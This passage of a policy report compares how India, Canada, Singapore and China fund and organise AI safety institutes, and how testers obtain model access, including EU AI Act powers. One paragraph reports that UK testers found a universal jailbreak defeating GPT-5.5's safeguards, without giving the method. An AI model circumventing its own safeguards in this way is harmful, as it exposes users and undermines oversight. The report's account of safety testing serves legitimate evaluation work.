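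In autumn 2026, Chaudhuri called for a working institute in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, though two years earlier he had been open to almost any form of organisation. He wrote that no Indian body was dedicated solely to testing the models that companies release to Indian users, and he wanted the institute to have a leader of the stature of those who built India's atomic and space programmes. He also mentioned that work on Indian benchmarks was under way, which answers a little of Vatsa's complaint.

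A separate Indian programme suggests that slow payment may be part of the problem with funding work this way. The education ministry supports three AI research centres for agriculture, health care and sustainable cities, each under a leading technical institute. Mukherjee reports in *Centre releases less than a fourth of AI CoE funds approved* that by August 2026, with about two-thirds of the five-year period gone, the government had released ₹2.33 billion (23.5%) of the ₹9.9 billion approved. The safety institute has a different ministry and different rules, so its partners may fare better, though a university that sets up a cell would be sensible to ask when it will be paid.

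### Canada's two streams

The Canadian government launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. A small office in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a government ministry, oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. The research has two streams, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

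CIFAR manages the first stream, in which researchers propose the work, and receives C$27 million for it. CIFAR is a Canadian research charity that has helped run the national AI strategy since 2017. The National Research Council (NRC), the government's research organisation, carries out the second stream, whose projects directly serve government priorities such as cybersecurity or involve safety institutes abroad. The remaining C$23 million goes to the NRC and the ministry's office, but the split is not publicly known.

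The government picks the subjects in the NRC's stream but leaves CIFAR's mostly to researchers. CIFAR steers its stream with Canada's three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. A research council advises it and meets monthly by video call. Catherine Régis of Mila and Nicolas Papernot of the Vector Institute co-direct the council, which started with nine other members from the three institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia. According to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, the programme chose its first topics with guidance from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Mila researcher Yoshua Bengio.

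This gives specialists control of the subject, but they have close ties to the people who receive the money. Mila and the Vector Institute both have projects in the programme, and each supplies one of the co-directors. In a small field, it would be hard to find qualified people with no such ties. CIFAR widened the pool of candidates somewhat by letting anyone active in Canadian AI apply for a seat on the council with a CV and a short statement.

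In June 2025, seven months after the launch, CIFAR announced ten one-year "Catalyst Grants" of C$100,000 each (Brooks 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). By the end of that year it had put C$2.4 million into 12 projects with more than 55 experts (Davidson 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). That is about 9% of CIFAR's C$27 million, compared with 20% a year if the money were divided evenly over five years. New programmes often start slowly, and in February 2026 CIFAR committed another C$1 million to four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, a British-led international programme, with up to C$165,000 a year for each (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

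Davidson highlights three results from the first year. One team is developing CIPHER, a system that helps civil-society groups detect coordinated disinformation, with a person checking its work. Mila's AI Safety Studio is designing safeguards for vulnerable people who use companion chatbots. The Vector Institute assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. The Vector study is the closest of the three to the British institute's work, although reliability and accuracy are broader subjects than the dangerous capabilities that the British tests focus on. Much less is public about the NRC stream's results, which is unfortunate because the government could use that stream to order regular tests.

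### Singapore's Digital Trust Centre

Singapore already had a suitable research centre when it decided to create an AI safety institute. In June 2022 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency that regulates and promotes the digital and media industries, appointed Nanyang Technological University to establish the Digital Trust Centre. The centre's original subjects were privacy protection, secure data sharing and digital identity, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave it S$50 million over five years, starting on 1 October 2022.

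On 22 May 2024, IMDA designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute. By then the centre had been receiving its grant for almost 20 months, and IMDA did not need to hold a competition or find a building.

The S$50 million is the budget of the whole centre, and no separate budget for the Singaporean safety institute is publicly known. The total averages S$10 million a year, and the centre also has to support research on other trust technologies and help companies use that research. Comparing the S$50 million directly with Canada's C$50 million would therefore make Singapore's spending on AI safety look larger than it is.

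IMDA is unusually involved in the institute's work. It chose the university, provides part of the grant, designated the institute and acts as its partner. Singapore AISI's *About Us* describes the two as jointly driving the country's work on AI safety, with the institute responsible for evaluation and testing. The institute also develops policy and builds partnerships abroad, which a university centre would struggle to do without a state agency. IMDA has its own AI testing framework and toolkit, AI Verify. The arrangement gives the researchers direct access to government, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the university or the agency made a decision.

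The centre also supports research at other universities and is supposed to draw the local research community into safety work, so some of its money and tasks probably reach the same kinds of laboratory that a consortium would include. Unlike in a consortium, one organisation remains responsible if a partner leaves.

### Speed, continuity and choice of subject

The table compares the three channels as these countries have used them. The Canadian column covers only CIFAR's stream, because the NRC works on government-directed projects.

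| | Commissioned projects: India | Research grants: Canada, through CIFAR | Core funding of a host: Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known money | No figure for partners | C$27 million of the institute's C$50 million over five years | S$50 million over five years for the whole centre |
| Who chooses the subject | IndiaAI sets themes; applicants propose projects | CIFAR, with advice from a council of researchers | The centre, in partnership with IMDA |
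| Time needed to start | Ten months from the second call to its winners | Seven months from launch to the first grants | Centre already running at designation |
| Duration | Project terms not publicly known; cells meant to last | One year for the first ten grants | Five years, from October 2022 |
| Typical products | Tools and frameworks | Research, tools and a study of 11 models | Evaluation and testing, as well as wider research |

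Core funding was the fastest, but Singapore had decided to create its centre two years earlier, for other reasons. A country without such a centre would have to build one first. Commissioning should also be quick, since the government knows what it wants and can go directly to a capable laboratory. India lost most of that speed by holding open competitions. It would be faster if the cells existed, because the hub could then assign work without asking for proposals.

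The main weakness of short grants is poor continuity. A Catalyst Grant can support up to two postdoctoral researchers, who are usually on temporary contracts. If they leave after a year, they take with them much of the practical knowledge of how a test works, such as which questions are ambiguous and which settings make a model fail for trivial reasons. A host can keep these researchers longer, but it also concentrates the funding risk. Singapore's present grant, for example, ends around September 2027 unless the funders extend it or have already arranged another. A consortium with several funders would not lose all its money at once.

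Grants let researchers propose subjects, which helps because they may notice a risk before officials do. A security agency might easily overlook companion chatbots, for example. The drawback is that nobody has to cover dull or awkward subjects. If CIFAR receives no good proposal on biological weapons, it cannot make a university write one. Canada's second stream is a sensible answer to this, at least in principle. India's ministry has more control because it sets the themes, and it has mostly chosen immediate domestic problems such as deepfakes and bias. Singapore can change direction through a conversation between the centre and IMDA, though this involves fewer people.

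### Repeated testing and local expertise

Critics of project funding can argue that it produces papers and tools when a safety institute mainly needs to test each new model. If a university tests a chatbot in March and the developer releases a successor in June, someone has to rerun the tests, replace questions that have leaked into the training data, and compare the results. This work is valuable to a government, but researchers learn little from it, so an academic panel is unlikely to fund the fourth run of an old test and a journal is unlikely to publish it.

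The Indian and Canadian records mostly fit this criticism. The 13 Indian projects are largely methods, frameworks and software. Some of these could help a tester, particularly Track-LLM and the penetration-testing tools, but no team has committed, in the published descriptions, to testing new models as they appear. The Vector Institute did test 11 models, which shows that a research programme can pay for a substantial evaluation. However, its results will become outdated as the models do, and CIFAR has not announced plans to repeat the tests regularly.

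Project funding can also support repeated testing. A government can contract a laboratory to test every major release for three years, as it would buy any other technical service. The NRC could take on such a task, and India's cells would suit it well, although India has so far commissioned tools instead. The criticism of project funding therefore applies strongly to one-year grants but much less to commissioned work, where the government specifies what it wants. Core funding makes repeated testing easier because the staff stay, and Singapore has taken a leading part in the Network's joint tests. But a host could spend its whole core grant on papers if nobody asked it for anything else.

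Supporters of dispersed funding can reply that local languages and uses need expertise that no central office has. Translating an English test is often not enough. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Marathi, or in the mix of Hindi and English that many people type. Testing for this requires native speakers who know how people phrase such requests and can judge whether the answer would really help. Evaluators also need to know the setting. To test a farming assistant for gender bias, for instance, they could ask the same question about credit or seeds as a man and as a woman and compare the advice, but only someone who knows Indian farming will notice which differences matter.

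This is a good argument, and India's projects on agriculture and health care are examples of it in practice. Canada has a similar interest, since CIFAR started a research network on linguistic inequality in November 2025. Chaudhuri makes the same point about developing countries in general, because tests from London or San Francisco poorly reflect their languages and risks.

However, this is mainly an argument for spreading out the people who write the tests. Once a linguist in Pune has written and checked 500 questions in Marathi, a small permanent team in Delhi can run them on every new model and send back only the answers that need a native speaker's judgement. Chaudhuri likewise writes that a benchmark is only as useful as the institution able to test against it. India has many people who could write such tests, but it has not yet appointed a permanent team to run them.

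India also has enough models and computers for a first attempt. The electronics ministry has presented three new Indian models supported by the IndiaAI Mission, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The largest, EKA-1, handles more than 100 Indian and foreign languages as well as programming languages. By June 2026, the mission had also arranged access to more than 45,000 graphics processors, the chips that run such models. The mission could require safety tests from the developers it pays, in the languages they say their models support, without asking a foreign company for permission. No independent safety test of the three models is publicly known.

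## China's network and its relation to the state

China's institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has eight prominent members and famous scientists as spokespeople but, unlike India's, no known source of funding. It held its opening event in Paris on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit. A few days earlier, *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office.

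No charter, list of officers or supervising ministry is publicly known. Outsiders have had to work out the association's position from speeches, event reports and interviews.

### The Chinese and English names

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name leaves out "research", replaces "network" with "association" and puts safety before development. Singer and colleagues think the order may be deliberate, with safety first for foreign audiences and development first at home. However, the founders have not always followed this pattern. An English report on the launch by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), puts development first in its title and safety first in its last paragraph. Some of the variation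 may be loose translation.

"Network" describes the organisation better than "association", because the members remain separate. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have avoided "network" in English to prevent confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The Chinese word for safety, 安全 (*ānquán*), also means security. A Chinese official who uses it about AI may mean keeping advanced systems under human control, protecting computers from attack, or stopping a chatbot from producing politically sensitive text. Official statements about AI safety are therefore weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than they appear in English translation. According to DigiChina, the balance between development and security is also one of Xi Jinping's core messages, so it is unsurprising that a Chinese institution has both words in its name.

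### The eight members

| Member | Kind of body | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Institutes for computer science, AI governance and international security |
| Peking University | University | Research on keeping AI systems in line with human values |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Public research institute | AI ethics, governance and safety |
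| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research institute | AI development; conferences with foreign scientists |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | AI development; safety benchmarks |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Helped organise the Paris launch |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Model testing, policy advice and links with industry |
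| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Body under the same ministry | Industrial research and support for trade associations |

The founders chose institutions that already worked on advanced AI, except for CCID, which has little connection with AI in particular. CCID coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and also works with the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to provide the kind of administrative support it gives to trade associations, or to represent industrial development among members more concerned with safety. Neither explanation has been publicly confirmed.

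The other members were fairly predictable. In October 2024, four months before the launch, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* recommended five Chinese bodies as the best contacts for a foreign AI safety institute. Three of them (CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI) became members, and a fourth belongs to Tsinghua. The fifth, the national standards committee TC260, did not join. It produces the government's main guidance on AI risks, so work on standards is largely outside the association.

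No commercial AI developer belongs to CnAISDA, although some member institutes build models themselves. The association listed the same eight members in July 2026 as at its launch.

### Tsinghua University and the leading figures

Tsinghua is the closest thing the association has to a coordinator. CnAISDA's published address and telephone number are at the university, and many of its experts work there. Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese academics often bring policy ideas to the party leadership and advise senior officials. University presidents are usually party officials, which keeps research priorities close to national goals. Tsinghua also has long-standing links with foreign universities. But no public document makes Tsinghua responsible for assigning work to the other seven members, and it has no obvious power to do so.

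Four people matter most in the association, which has no publicly known director. Its website initially listed ten experts without giving their roles in the association.

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its AI college. He helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western scientists have signed warnings about threats to human existence. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and said that without action it would certainly eliminate humans.

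Xue Lan, a specialist in public policy, runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the advisory body that wrote the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms for AI, which included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. He and Yao also co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks. Xue chaired the Paris launch.

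Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, introduced CnAISDA to English-speaking readers in a *South China Morning Post* article. She also used the article to defend open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that such models might be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. She was the association's most prominent public advocate, but its website did not mention her in mid-2025 and she had no known position in it.

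Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation. He has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also runs a separate institute in Beijing that had hoped to become the national AI safety body.

Before 2025, all four had spent years warning publicly about AI or working on rules for it. They already held their views and had access to government when the association gave them a shared platform.

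### From the Third Plenum to the Paris launch

Chinese scientists became more interested in a national institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. At BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists supported the idea. That month Zeng announced a Chinese AI Safety Network. According to Elmgren and Guest in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, in July Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who also leads an institute at Tsinghua, publicly called for a Chinese body that could work with the foreign ones.

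The Communist Party's leadership made AI safety a formal policy goal in the same month. The Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social plans for the next five years, decided to establish "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed this goal alongside public dangers such as pandemics and cyber-attacks, but did not name the AI risks the system should cover. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, calling for research on frontier safety and on the control of general-purpose models.

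Some observers took the decision as a sign that a national institute was coming. The text did not promise one, but local groups prepared for the possibility. A Shanghai body opened in July 2024, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance followed in September under Zeng's direction. The Beijing institute shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. The owners of several new websites also claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute.

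CnAISDA's eventual name was already in use in September 2024, when Zeng spoke at the United Nations and showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He presented the network as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. DigiChina found a website with the same Chinese name that the Internet Archive first recorded that month. The site listed no people or organisations, and CnAISDA later used a different address. It is unclear whether Zeng's network of June 2024 developed into CnAISDA or was just based on a similar idea.

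In November 2024, Elmgren and Guest gave three reasons for the delay. The Beijing and Shanghai bodies were competing for promotion to the national level, and there may have been similar competition inside the government over staff, location and goals. Chinese leaders might also have disliked copying a British and American model. Finally, they risked embarrassment if they founded an institute to join an international group that then refused them. The Network first met in San Francisco that month, without China as a member.

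A consortium dealt with the first of these problems because the government didn't have to choose a winner. Two Shanghai institutions joined alongside the large Beijing ones. Beijing-AISI and its Shanghai rival did not join, but Zeng took part through the Institute of Automation. China could also cite the consortia in Canada, France and India as examples.

The rival organisations continued to operate after the compromise. According to a profile from the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, Beijing-AISI shares its work with provinces and cities across the country and amplifies China's voice, which sounds much like a national role. The Liu Chao Lab (2025) also reports that Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chaired the opening of another body, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance. A foreign institute can therefore approach Zeng through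 at least three organisations.

CnAISDA also did not become the supervision system that the Third Plenum had asked for. It has no known power to inspect a company or order a test. In September 2026, more than two years after the plenum, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still calling for China to quickly establish a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

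### Evidence of government support

The organisers claimed government backing from the start. Tsinghua's report on the launch says the members established the association with the Chinese government's support, and Fu used almost the same words in her article. Xue told the Paris audience that the association would help implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry had published in 2023. He called it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent China in dealings with the other institutes. The speakers included the director of an AI testing laboratory at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

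Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, but in June 2025 they could not say which government department had given the network its support. They thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, which had recently become more involved in AI policy. They found no separate staff, research teams or budget for the network, and its website existed only in English.

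The following month, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Huo Fupeng, who directs the NDRC's Center for Innovation-Driven Development, said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". This was the first public confirmation by an official, according to *Special Edition* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. Huo's appearance fits the guess about the NDRC. But he did not say that the commission supervised the association, and "support" could mean anything from regular funding to permission to use the country's name.

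Little else has changed. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest again reported, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget and no website in Chinese. In July 2026, the association described itself in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). It named its founding institutions and claimed to represent China, but mentioned no ministry, secretariat or source of money. No supervisor was publicly known by December 2026.

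The state can still influence the association through its members. CAICT and CCID come under the industry ministry, and DigiChina notes that all eight institutions are subject to state supervision. INESIA's supervisors have similar influence in France, but the French government has named them, so foreign governments know who backs the institute. CnAISDA's foreign contacts cannot tell whether a statement by the association binds any ministry.

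None of the eight institutions belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content and much of the country's AI regulation. The CAC works through the standards committee TC260, which published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. A second version followed a year later, with more than 30 detailed measures for developing, deploying and using AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A third followed in September 2026. The frameworks are voluntary, but companies have good reason to read guidance from their regulator. On domestic policy, CnAISDA would have to compete with the CAC, which is well established and more powerful.

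The same Geopolitechs article predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body China was then planning, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Two days later CnAISDA held an event in Shanghai and was still presenting itself as China's representative to foreign institutes, so the new organization had not replaced it, at least formally.

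### Events and publications since the launch

CnAISDA's known activity consists mostly of events. More than 60 specialists took part in the Paris launch, about 150 people registered to attend, and Tsinghua claimed an online audience of over 140,000. The organisers presented six proposals for international cooperation. They wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for negotiations, with AI safety institutes leading discussions of common risks and sharing good practice. They also proposed scientific agreement on red lines (things no AI system should be able or allowed to do) and early-warning thresholds for systems that might threaten humanity's existence. Other proposals covered terrorism and organised crime, shared safety research, and help for developing countries.

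The thresholds were the most ambitious idea. Using one requires choosing a dangerous ability, deciding how to measure it, setting the score at which developers must act, and testing each new model against that score. The launch document called for thresholds but did not set any. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published some under its own name, in a framework produced with Concordia AI that covers dangers such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and systems that copy themselves. This gave CnAISDA an obvious opportunity to adopt a common standard for its members, but there is no public sign that it did.

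The association organised its largest event the same month, a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. The speakers included Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Xue and the heads of CAICT and CCID. CAICT's leader, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered the warning significant because CAICT influences standards and testing. Concordia AI is informed but not detached, since it works with Shanghai AI Laboratory and its chief executive signed a joint warning with Yao, Xue and Fu that week.

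In July 2026 CnAISDA was at the conference again, where it held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes. Yao opened the meeting by presenting Tsinghua's latest work on safety testing, including automated testing, and named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a maturity model, a scale for rating how well an organisation manages AI safety.

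The participants then discussed test methods, the mutual recognition of standards and the role of AI safety institutes. This was closer to an institute's technical work than the launch had been, and a private meeting may allow franker conversation than a public one. But the published account mentions critical infrastructure only in the title, and it announces no joint project. The speakers presented work from their own institutions.

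No later CnAISDA activity was publicly known as of December 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026), which follows the field closely, do not mention the association between May and the end of October. They do cover the new TC260 framework, talks between China and the United States, and a safety department at ByteDance. The headlines are weak evidence of inactivity, since an article may mention CnAISDA in its text, but they give some idea of where Chinese AI safety policy was happening.

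### The companies' safety commitments

The most specific document released under the association's name is a set of voluntary promises by Chinese companies. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a trade group that CAICT helps lead, published the first version in December 2024, before CnAISDA existed. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The text closely resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

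The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about their models and advance research on frontier safety. CAICT then began collecting examples of how companies carried out these promises.

CnAISDA released a revised version at its session in July 2025. The first five commitments stayed the same. In the sixth, companies now commit to preventing risks in "frontier fields" and better assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. It no longer mentions agents or embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines), and it does not define the frontier risks, so a company could comply by running almost any safety programme, or claim that a particular danger falls outside the commitment. In a new seventh commitment, companies agree to take part in international discussions and share good practice.

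Sources differ on who supports the new version. Concordia AI reports that a website by CAICT and the alliance lists five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) besides the original 17. AI Frontiers reports that several important companies, notably DeepSeek, were absent from the second round. Both can be right if the website still lists companies that signed in 2024 but did not sign again. In that case, DeepSeek would remain a signatory to the original promises but would not have endorsed the revision. Its absence shows that CnAISDA could not count on China's best-known AI developer to sign a text released at CnAISDA's own event. It does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek objects to safety testing, since the changes were small and its reasons are not publicly known.

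It is also hard to check whether the companies keep their promises. The website lists 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found the descriptions fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, Zhipu AI in 2024 and MiniMax and 01.AI in 2025, but none had fulfilled them by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Compliance by foreign signatories was also uneven.

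CAICT would probably have revised the commitments even without CnAISDA, because it already had the trade group, the signatories and the collection of practices. CnAISDA gave the revision a prominent platform and perhaps contributed the new promise on international engagement, which matches CnAISDA's purpose.

### A loose label or a useful contact point

Shortly after the Paris summit, the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author had attended several side events there, argued that CnAISDA was a loose network rather than a real organisation, with no secretariat or executive body. The author thought that the government either had not decided how to handle AI safety or preferred to leave things as they were, and that the research institutions had no agreed leader. The author expected the network to represent China in conversations with foreign institutes but doubted that a list of famous members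 would achieve much without an agenda, authority and resources.

Singer and colleagues accept most of these facts but value CnAISDA more highly. They argue that a clear point of contact helps foreigners even if it adds no new capacity. They also think CnAISDA gives experts who worry about catastrophic risk more political standing to use in domestic debates. The disagreement is mainly about whether a platform without staff can change what officials and companies do.

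The case for a contact point is reasonable. Before the launch, Elmgren and Guest explained that foreign institutes had to guess which Chinese organisations had authority, and might spend time on several unimportant ones. CnAISDA gives them one organisation to contact and a set of people whom the government is willing to let speak for the country. The delegations at the 2026 meeting suggest that foreigners find this useful. However, Elmgren and Guest also expected that a single body with an official mandate would manage relations among Chinese institutions and have a regular way of bringing questions to party leaders. The association has no known mandate or procedure for either, so a foreign official who wants a decision still depends on the personal connections of people such as Fu and Xue.

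It is harder to judge whether CnAISDA has made its experts more influential. Chinese leaders have spoken more about the dangers these experts describe. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of unprecedented risks and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that China must keep improving its measures against loss of control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech, but it collects only encouraging statements, and MIRI is an American research institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI. Still, the words are Xi's own, and they are close to what Yao and Zeng have said for years.

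Singer and colleagues suggest that the people behind CnAISDA may have influenced the leadership. This is possible given the timing, since the Politburo met two months after the launch. But the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a CnAISDA member. Xi had also sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, before the association existed. The leadership had several ways to hear these concerns, and there is no public evidence that CnAISDA was decisive.

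Chinese companies and regulators had changed less by the summer of 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) described developers that treated safety as following government rules and gave little priority to loss of control, and regulators that cared mostly about information security and political content. These findings rest on conversations with unnamed contacts at one conference. They may also be slightly dated, because Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had raised both loss of control and biological risks. That regulator is outside the association, so the change is weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence.

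The members also differ in their priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank is probably CAICT, which Concordia AI describes in the same words elsewhere. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT also still runs safety assessments under its own name. The association has not published a common view of the risks, though it may have tried to bring its members to one.

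Geopolitechs' description of the association as a loose label has held up for almost two years. The description would be less convincing if the association had a named secretariat with paid staff, if a ministry publicly accepted responsibility for it, or if several members carried out a test together. It would gain support if foreign institutes kept making agreements with individual members, or if the association did nothing between one Shanghai conference and the next. Singer and colleagues are probably right that the association makes contact easier, but their hope that it would strengthen particular experts at home remains unproven. Evidence of the experts' influence could include a regulation that adopted the association's warning thresholds or an official document that cited its advice.

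## How a consortium gets access to models and tests them

CnAISDA has no publicly known test of its own, but several of its members test AI models under their own names, as do the members of France's INESIA. In an evaluation, an institute chooses a model, obtains access to it, protects the secrets involved, runs the test, checks and reports the results, and then repeats the work on the next model. A government office does all of this under one management, while a consortium has to agree in advance on who does what. A consortium usually has the most trouble obtaining access.

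### Choosing the model

In a government office, one person or team can decide which model to test next. For example, the UK AI Security Institute chose two Chinese models for a comparison in 2026 because each seemed like it might be the most capable model of its kind at hacking. The EU's AI Office can also plan a test before the public hears of a model, because the law requires developers to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

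A consortium needs a common list of models and a coordinator who can assign the less interesting ones, or its members may all test the same famous model. CAICT, a CnAISDA member, leaves much of the choice to companies, which register their models for its next round of tests. This takes few resources and avoids arguments, but a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

### Access by voluntary agreement

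Institutes mostly depend on the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The two sides agree on who may use the model, for how long and with which safeguards switched off, and on what the institute may publish. A government office signs this agreement once, through its department, but a consortium without legal personality may need several signatures. The testers then usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it questions while the model stays on the developer's computers.

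ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency, not an AI safety institute, but its dealings with two American developers in 2026 show how much the wait for voluntary access can vary. According to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, ENISA could use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September. It waited five months for Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, agreed in principle to give ENISA access in June, and provided it in September.

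Clubic's *Claude Mythos arrive à l'ENISA, mais l'Europe veut garder ses données* describes two issues that held up the agreement. Anthropic wanted the US government's approval before giving any foreign government access, and Washington had already blocked, on national security grounds, several attempts to give more users access. The two sides also had to agree on how much Anthropic would see of the European systems that ENISA examined with the model. Senior Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to press for access, and 30 members of the European Parliament wrote a letter supporting it. A university department would struggle to get that kind of support, so a consortium needs its supervisor to negotiate.

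Even a signed agreement may not last or cover the next model. In June the US government imposed export restrictions that forced Anthropic to temporarily suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe obtient enfin l'accès à Mythos, le puissant modèle IA d'Anthropic*. When ENISA finally received Mythos 5, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told a parliamentary inquiry in April that nobody had a solution to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). He meant digital services in general, but testers who rely on a foreign developer's servers have the same problem.

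Voluntary access can also end before the testers have finished. Specialists at the UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This criticism is fair with regard to the safeguards. The UK institute is the best-equipped government office in the field, so a consortium should not expect better terms.

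### Access by law: the EU AI Office

The EU is the main exception to the rule that institutes need a developer's consent to access its models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the office to evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the act when the documents it has supplied are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards before it asks for the model.

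Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the kind of access and a deadline. It can ask for access to an API, the source code, the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or the computers that host the model. Testers can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, and the Commission may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to disable logging so that the company does not learn which questions the testers ask. These rules came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

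A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the European market if it finds initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most extensive any government has claimed over frontier AI.

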